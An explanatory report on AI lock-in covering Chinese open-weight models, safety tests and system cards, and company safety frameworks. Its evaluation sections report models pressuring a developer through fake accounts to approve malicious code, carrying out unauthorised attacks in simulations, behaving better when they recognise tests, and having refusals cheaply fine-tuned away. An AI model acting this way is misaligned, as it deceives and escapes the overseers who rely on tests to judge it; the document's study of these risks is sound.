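GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o by OpenAI's own measure. In the company's tests with prompts designed to provoke flattery, GPT-5 reduced the share of flattering replies from 14.5% to under 6%. Families had also begun to sue OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives to take their own lives. GPT-5 became available in August 2025, but OpenAI kept GPT-4o for another six months because some customers valued it. That delay was short compared with the telephone and Wi-Fi cases, and OpenAI could end it without anyone else's agreement.

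### Open-weight models as later entrants

A developer can't retire an open-weight model in this way. It can publish a better version and stop offering the old one, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to update it and whether to monitor how people use it. The company using the model may not be the one running it, since some firms rent out servers with open-weight models already installed.

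Chinese developers have become the leading suppliers of open-weight models. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional advisory body in April that American companies were racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while Chinese developers aimed to reach as many users as possible with good-enough models. American companies once led in open models too, but Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that by November the best American open-weight model was tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

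This worried Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. Their committees' report, published on 20 November 2026, examines three American companies.

| Company | Chinese model | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
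| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot | Composer 2, the main model in Cursor |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | Various, each with at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs |

The chairmen did not present these companies as a representative sample. Wider use is difficult to measure. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading online library of open models over the preceding year, but a download may lead to a brief experiment or to a service with millions of users. Spending is no better a guide. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, because the weights were free and they ran the models on their own or other companies' computers.

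### The warning about removal

The chairmen compare Chinese AI models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the new report warns that removing Chinese models would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

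The chairmen's own foreword is more careful. It uses "years" for equipment such as Huawei's and says that replacing products derived from an AI model can take months. This fits DoorDash's estimate of up to six months for its hardest case. Removing a model doesn't require physical work on masts, and a company that knows where it uses the model can start immediately.

Finding the models could take longer than replacing them. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product, and that product's buyers may build it into their own products. If four companies form such a chain and each waits for its supplier to finish before starting its own six-month replacement, the last will finish after two years. Even the first company's use of the model can be hard for outsiders to detect, as with Composer 2.

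The chairmen also fear that China will make dependence more expensive. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A company could normally keep using the copy it already has, as IANS points out, but it might fall behind competitors with newer models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), says it is uncertain whether the Chinese developers' business strategies are viable in the long term. The developers may therefore have to raise prices, or some may stop releasing models.

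None of this is lock-in yet, because companies that stay with Chinese models are mostly choosing what suits them best, even if their choice creates risks for others. The chairmen themselves found that no American open-weight model offered the same combination of price and performance.

A US congressional advisory body sees a stronger form of path dependence. It believes Chinese developers have a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", partly because the use of AI in Chinese factories and logistics produces data that improves the models, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. American downloads don't necessarily supply such data. When Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, for example, its customers' conversations don't automatically go to Alibaba.

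### Proposed limits and the case for access

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want the government to support American open-weight models and to test Chinese ones systematically. They would keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow procedure for exceptions in the federal case. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would address hidden copies more directly than a ban.

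These limits would leave most private use legal. The Department of Homeland Security already banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' computer systems in October, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports.

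Supporters of open-weight models argue that these models protect customers from lock-in. A company with its own copy can keep using it if the supplier raises prices or retires the model, and can adapt it without sending confidential data to anyone. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, makes this case but concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

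Startups have the most immediate interest in low prices. In July 2026, nearly 200 of them asked the Trump administration not to block access to Chinese models (Constantin (2026), *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked for targeted safeguards instead. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models, also citing lower costs (Dille (2026), *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

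Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when more people run models of any kind. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and cheap alternatives threaten that business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, but that it was difficult to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use. According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), he wanted mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models. Income is an imperfect guide, though, because OpenAI also sells hosted models yet joined the companies arguing against curbs on open ones.

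### Which safety properties change

A company that moves from one hosted model to another gets different refusals, filters and rules for storing data. If it moves to a downloaded model, it also takes over jobs that the developer used to do.

| Safety property | Hosted by the developer | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a fault | The developer can do it for everyone | Each operator must update its own copy |
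| Withdrawing a dangerous model | The developer can do it | Nobody can withdraw every copy |
| Watching for misuse | The developer and the customer can do it | Only the operator can do it |
| Refusing harmful requests | Training, plus filters the developer controls | Training, which the operator can undo, plus any filters it adds |
| Protecting users' data | Data goes to the developer | Data stays with the operator |

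Downloaded weights do better in the last row, at least for a company with secure computers. The committees agreed that running Chinese models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Downloaded weights also let a careful company add its own filters and monitoring, and they protect it from a sudden change like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025.

Refusals are much easier to remove from a downloaded model. The chairmen cite an assessment of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. Modifications costing an estimated $4,400 cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Without human help, the model could build complete tools for breaking into computer systems. An American developer judged this ability comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months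 earlier. One company's decision to restrict access therefore kept this level of ability from the public for only a few months.

Limiting American companies' use of Chinese models can reduce the risk from faults in those companies' own products, but it would do little to stop criminals, who would still have the weights. In the autumn of 2026, attackers broke into several large South Korean financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. They would have had the same model even if Airbnb and DoorDash had never used a Chinese one.

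Some of those faults are hard to find. Bot Mutiny reports that the chairmen cited research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. A company that switched coding models would probably test the new one on its usual programming tasks, see good results and miss the problem, because few companies have a reason to mention Chinese politics when requesting software.

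## Tests used to judge whether models are safe

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, and usually publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model. Individual tests can quickly become useless because models reach top scores or the questions leak. The main categories of harm that developers test for and the format of the report have lasted longer. A report can therefore look thorough even if nobody has shown that its tests work.

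### The parts of a safety evaluation

An evaluation of prompt injection, for example, could have these five parts.

1. The list of hazards names the harms the developer is looking for. Prompt injection might be one of twenty.
2. The test tasks create situations in which the harm could occur. Testers might ask an assistant to summarise 1,000 emails, each with a hidden instruction from an attacker.
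3. The scoring rule turns the model's behaviour into a number, such as the share of hidden instructions it ignored. Another AI model often does the marking.
4. The threshold determines what follows from the score. A developer might delay the release if the model obeys more than five of the instructions.
5. The published report tells outsiders what the developer tested and what it found.

The scoring rule can change the result as much as the tasks do. A model that resists 99% of attacks, each independent of the others, scores 99% if every attack counts separately, but has a 37% chance of passing (0.99^100) if it must resist 100 attacks in a row. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the stricter kind of rule for some jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model fails if any succeeds.

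Tests can also count acceptable answers as failures. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's score of 0.868 for hateful content and found that requests to translate offensive text had caused it. Those requests did not break its policies.

Some tests have no threshold for what counts as a worrying result. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a description of one, in which the company Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be a cause for concern.

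### Three OpenAI system cards

OpenAI has published system cards since GPT-4, so we can see which parts have lasted. The table compares the cards for GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra and gives examples of the tests and outside testers.

| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Part of a heading on all weapons | Separate category | Separate category |
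| Cyberattacks | Separate heading | Separate category | Separate category |
| AI acting alone or improving AI | "Risky emergent behaviors" | AI self-improvement | AI self-improvement |
| Named tests | RealToxicityPrompts, TruthfulQA | StrongReject, ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, HealthBench | Blocker Deception, Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench |
| Outside testers | Alignment Research Center | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, UK AI Security Institute | SecureBio, Sequitur Research, UK AI Security Institute |

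Tests for the most severe hazards have persisted and become more formal. In 2023 OpenAI mostly described what experts had managed to get GPT-4 to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its biology tests by which of two capability thresholds, High or Critical, they help to assess. Two broader concerns, economic effects and the risk of speeding up an AI race, were among the 12 headings in GPT-4's card but had no headings in GPT-5's.

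Categories of harmful content have also been fairly stable. In December 2025 OpenAI scored GPT-5.2 on 11 of them, and harassment, hate, extremism and violence were all in GPT-5.5's system card too. But OpenAI changed how it scores them. GPT-5.2's score measured whether the model's output broke OpenAI's rules, while the score for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 also took the model's actions into account. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

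OpenAI has dropped some named tests and kept others. It used RealToxicityPrompts and TruthfulQA for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5. Attacks written by other AI models have replaced StrongReject, a fixed set of jailbreaks used for GPT-5. Several tests from GPT-5's system card are still in use. GPT-6 Astra's card reports HealthBench, which measures the quality of health advice. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in late October for a biology model, includes ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and a test on solving problems in virology experiments.

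Other tests appear or disappear within weeks. The table of contents in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, lists a test called Coding Deception and a fixed set of jailbreaks. Neither has a heading in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October. That card adds a test called Blocker Deception, which also appears in the GPT-6.2 card, and keeps a test of what a model does when its search tool is broken. The October card covers different models, so OpenAI may not have abandoned all the tests it leaves out.

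Outside testers have lasted longer than many of the tests. The team at the Alignment Research Center that checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources later became METR, a separate nonprofit that also tested GPT-5. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested both GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It is easier for a developer to invite back a tester it already has a secure way to work with than to find a new one.

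OpenAI's cards are weak evidence about the whole industry, because the company chooses what to test and publish, and other developers may organise their reports quite differently. Three cards also give little information about the models released between them. They do show that one leading developer can replace its tests without anyone else's agreement, whereas a telephone company could not replace SS7 on its own.

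### What keeps a test in use

The main reason to keep using a test is to compare new models with earlier ones. OpenAI partly avoids the need to keep old tests by running new ones on its older models too. Outsiders can do this only while the older models are available, so when a hosted model is retired, they may permanently lose the ability to compare it with newer models on new tests.

Shared software also makes tests easier to keep. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a free program called Inspect in May 2024. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for presenting them to a model and a rule for scoring the answers. Once someone has written a test in this form, others can run it on models from different developers with few changes. METR has switched from its own software to Inspect, which suggests Inspect is becoming a de facto standard.

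But Inspect also makes new tests easier to build, so it locks in the form of tests more than their content. AISI uses Petri, a tool that runs on Inspect, to simulate whole situations with language models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a new evaluation made this way. AISI asked models to complete a simulated cybersecurity exercise and watched whether they attacked targets outside it, which were also simulated.

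Time pressure probably favours existing tests too. SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Eighteen days is enough time to run existing tests, but leaves little time to design a new one and check that it works.

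### Why tests wear out

A test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI dropped two of its prompt injection tests for this reason, and their replacement is already nearly uninformative too. The share of indirect attacks that its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. Failures fell from about one in 27 attacks to one in 476, which is a large improvement, but the next model can gain at most 0.21 percentage points.

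Harder tests may not stay useful much longer. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces Zero Energy, which AISI calls its hardest cyber range to date. It simulates a company network with no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. The test clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but it can't show which of the newer two is better or measure further progress.

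Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also built a private test from recently disclosed flaws, because public tests can leak. The model found and used two previously unknown flaws, a result that memory cannot explain.

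Keeping test data secret also has drawbacks. For Bio-Probe, which asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. A model is unlikely to have seen the answers, but outsiders can't repeat the test, and with so few results, a single unusual experiment can noticeably change the score. Once the academics publish, the test will also lose much of its protection against models having seen the answers.

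The third problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks it takes to be real and never in tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test tasks, testers will see it misbehave in 1% of them. If its successor recognises 96%, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% and may conclude that the new model is five times safer, although both models behave the same in real use.

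This is already a practical difficulty. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. The scores alone can't refute this judgement.

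Testers can disagree about the same results. During an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the tests.

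New questions can solve the problems of leaks and top scores, but a model may recognise a new test as easily as an old one. More realistic tests should be harder to recognise. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

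### AILuminate's 12 hazards

AILuminate is an attempt to give the industry one shared test. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, released version 1.0 in December 2024. It has 12 hazard categories:

- violent crimes
- non-violent crimes
- sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- weapons capable of mass harm
- suicide and self-harm
- hate
- privacy
- defamation
- intellectual property
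- sexual content
- specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice

MLCommons wrote about 24,000 prompts and kept half of them secret, so that developers could practise on one half without seeing the other. It grades a model from "poor" to "excellent", mostly by comparing the model's share of unsafe answers with that of a group of reference models. The first results covered models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These results show that MLCommons could test the main suppliers' models, but not that the suppliers use the grades to decide whether to release a model.

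The list of hazards has spread further than the benchmark. An early version from April 2024 had 13 categories, and Meta used them for Llama Guard 3, a model that filters unsafe requests and answers. By December, MLCommons had cut the list to 12, with no separate category for elections. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, still used the older 13. The difference is minor, but it shows how a list can stay in use after the benchmark it was made for has changed, once other developers have trained software on it.

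A fixed list can also miss new concerns. OpenAI's 11 content categories for GPT-5.2 included mental health and emotional reliance on the model, neither of which is a separate category among AILuminate's 12. AILuminate covers defamation and intellectual property, which OpenAI's 11 do not. AILuminate version 1.0 also tests single answers to single prompts. That suited the chatbots of 2024, but an AI agent can do harm over a hundred steps that each look harmless.

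### How a poor measure becomes the norm

In July 2024, researchers led by Richard Ren at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, asked in a paper called *Safetywashing* whether safety tests measured anything separate from general ability. They combined each model's scores on common tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely this correlated with the models' scores on safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores always ranked models in the same order, and 0 would mean that they had no consistent relationship.

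Models' capability rankings had a correlation of around 0.8 with their rankings on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Differences in capability ranking could therefore account for about 64% (0.8 squared) of the differences in ranking on these tests. Capability correlated only weakly with results on some other tests. More capable models did worse on a test that counts knowledge useful for making weapons as a danger.

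The paper's title refers to presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. A test whose scores correlate strongly with capability can still be useful, since an assistant that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users. But a developer could improve its score by training a larger model, and that model might also be better at causing harm. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers favour tests whose scores do not rise automatically with capability.

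TruthfulQA shows how such a test can become a norm. The AI platform Hugging Face made it one of six tests on a popular public leaderboard for open models. This gave developers a reason to report their scores and improve them, and leaving the score out could look like hiding a bad result. Hugging Face replaced all six tests in June 2024 because many models were reaching high scores and some had probably been trained on the questions. It could make the change for everyone because it controlled the leaderboard, much as browser makers could change what counted as a secure website. A law or technical standard that named a particular test would take longer to revise.

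Several newer evaluations do not simply reward capability. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercise, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for detecting misbehaviour than its predecessor's. SecureBio found that, with OpenAI's separate filters off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of dangerous biological orders, whereas earlier models had usually refused. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test.

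These examples show that testers can avoid the fault Ren's group described, but finding out how common it still is would require repeating the 2024 analysis on current tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as its predecessor on all the company's tests of responses to harmful requests. This could be due to better safety training or greater general ability.

### Risk reports and outside reviews

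Anthropic publishes risk reports alongside its system cards to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, using test results as part of the evidence. Its *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour the developers did not intend. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations because it may be more common than the company believes.

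In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. This was their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

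If the reports agree that a model is safe mainly because it cannot yet cause a catastrophe, that agreement will not last long, since the argument weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic would then have to rely on evidence that the model has no dangerous goals or that monitoring would catch it, which METR found the least convincing part of the report. Two reports a year apart could both conclude that risk is low, but for very different reasons.

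The format has become routine. It began with a 2025 pilot, in which Anthropic wrote a case about its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models and shared unpublished material with METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out that October, and METR (2026) used the same approach for Claude Opus 4.6 the following March. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

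The form of this evidence therefore seems to be settling before anyone has established that the underlying methods work. This is not lock-in so far, because only two organisations are involved in these reviews and they can change the arrangement fairly easily. For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. For the November review, METR had much more access to unpublished data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the removals affected the findings.

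A stable format can also expose weak evidence, because readers know where to look for the argument and can compare one review with the next. But other companies or regulators might copy the format and treat a completed report as proof of safety. They could reduce this risk by requiring evidence that the testing methods find problems when they exist. For example, a developer could secretly train some models to misbehave and give them to testers along with normal ones. If the testers found only three of ten misbehaving models, a clean result for the next model would be weak evidence that it was safe.

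## Company safety frameworks and the laws modelled on them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The European Union, California and New York then adopted rules that require companies to have a framework but let them decide most of its contents. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known part of its framework, an implied promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough.

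### How a framework is meant to work

ARC Evals, now called METR, came up with the design and named it a responsible scaling policy (RSP). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses biological weapons as an example. Simplified, a policy for that danger has five steps.

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as guiding a would-be terrorist through the making of a biological weapon.
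2. It sets a threshold, meaning a finding that would show its current protections are no longer enough.
3. It tests its models often enough to get a warning before they reach the threshold.
4. If a model gets there, the developer adds safeguards. It has to stop users from getting this kind of help and protect the model's weights from thieves.
5. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer stops. Without reliable protection against misuse, it doesn't deploy the model, even inside the company. Without good enough security, it doesn't develop further models with that capability.

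METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found a danger. The approach depends on the tests giving clear results, and METR warned that the science behind them was very new.

The proposal also allowed a company to continue in some cases if other developers were creating unacceptable risks, provided it told its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

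### From one company to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its article. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with the framework that inspired the policy. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

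OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI added an escape clause of its own that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Also in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. They included Amazon, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, as well as the three companies that already had frameworks. Each agreed to publish a framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Nobody could enforce the commitments, and each company chose its own thresholds, but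 governments now expected the whole industry to do what only three developers had done before.

### What the laws took from the template

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2026. The code's chapter on safety and security covers only the most capable models.

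California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that made it similar to SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

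| Element | ARC Evals' proposal (2023) | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Developer sets them | Developer sets them, along with criteria for acceptable risk | Developer sets and describes them | Much as in California |
| Tests | Developer looks for early warning signs | Required, usually with outside testers as well | Developer describes its tests and follows its description | Much as in California |
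| Safeguards | Must stay ahead of dangerous capabilities | Must keep risk acceptable | Developer describes its safeguards and applies them | Much as in California |
| Publication | Outsiders can check and criticise the policy | Framework goes to EU officials, with public summaries where needed | Framework, and a report with each new model | Much as in California |
| Incident reports | Not among the main components | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
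| Duty to pause | Yes, with an escape clause | Developer proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable | None | None |

The last row differs most from the original template. Lawmakers in both states had considered a stronger rule. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban, but the amendments removed the ban. The EU code directs developers to stop in some circumstances, though each developer writes the criteria and is the first to apply them.

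The two state laws also face opposition in Washington. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported a revived push to override state rules, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding one would require a court ruling or an act of Congress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, still lists SB 53 among the laws the company handles in separate compliance documents.

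### Anthropic drops the pause

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its policy. The changelog and version history list nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Some changes eased a standard shortly before the company had to meet it. For example, version 2.2, from 14 May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026), and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

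Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic removed the earlier versions' description of the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also split its safeguards into two lists: measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to take alone. Anthropic moved protection of model weights against hackers working for governments to the second list. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones.

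Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still lists two situations in which the company would delay development. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. If the risk from the industry as a whole is high and Anthropic wants to proceed partly because its own models add little to it, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Proceeding on that basis is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which have no exception for companies that add only a little risk.

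A less noticed change concerned the old policy's threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic had published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 anyway, so the old rule still had some effect at the end.

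### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the new version. The first was that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

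The second was that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company in this position can add safeguards as a precaution, but it has only weak evidence for persuading its rivals or a government to act.

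Anthropic's third reason was political. It had hoped that governments would help provide the highest safeguards by the time models became dangerous enough to need them, but governments had moved slowly and put more weight on competitiveness. The research organisation RAND, which defined one security standard meant to stop the most capable government hackers, says that meeting it is "currently not possible".

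Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the original idea and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that the main aims were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that could feed into law, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. The push for urgent work on safeguards partly succeeded. Anthropic built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky believes it would not have made them so hard to evade without something like the RSP.

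Karnofsky also thinks rigid promises can do harm, because staff may follow the letter of a badly chosen rule and neglect more useful work. Anthropic's emphasis on protecting model weights, for example, may have led it to underinvest in ordinary security. Williams and Freund note that if crossing a threshold means costly safeguards or a pause, a company has a reason to decide that it hasn't crossed it.

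The competition argument resembles the case of the 100 telephone operators, in which each operator does best by waiting for the others. Anthropic's policy describes the situation as a collective action problem. Karnofsky, however, does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and doubts that rivals would slow down if Anthropic did. If he is right, companies could not arrange among themselves the kind of common deadline that would have led the operators to act.

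### The critics' reasons

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI company are worthless. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and since 2024 a footnote had let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

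Williams and Freund at first leaned against the change but later became more positive about it. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option. Their main worry is that a report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk and justifies going ahead will get much less attention than a broken pause commitment, which would have brought public scrutiny and possibly government action. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

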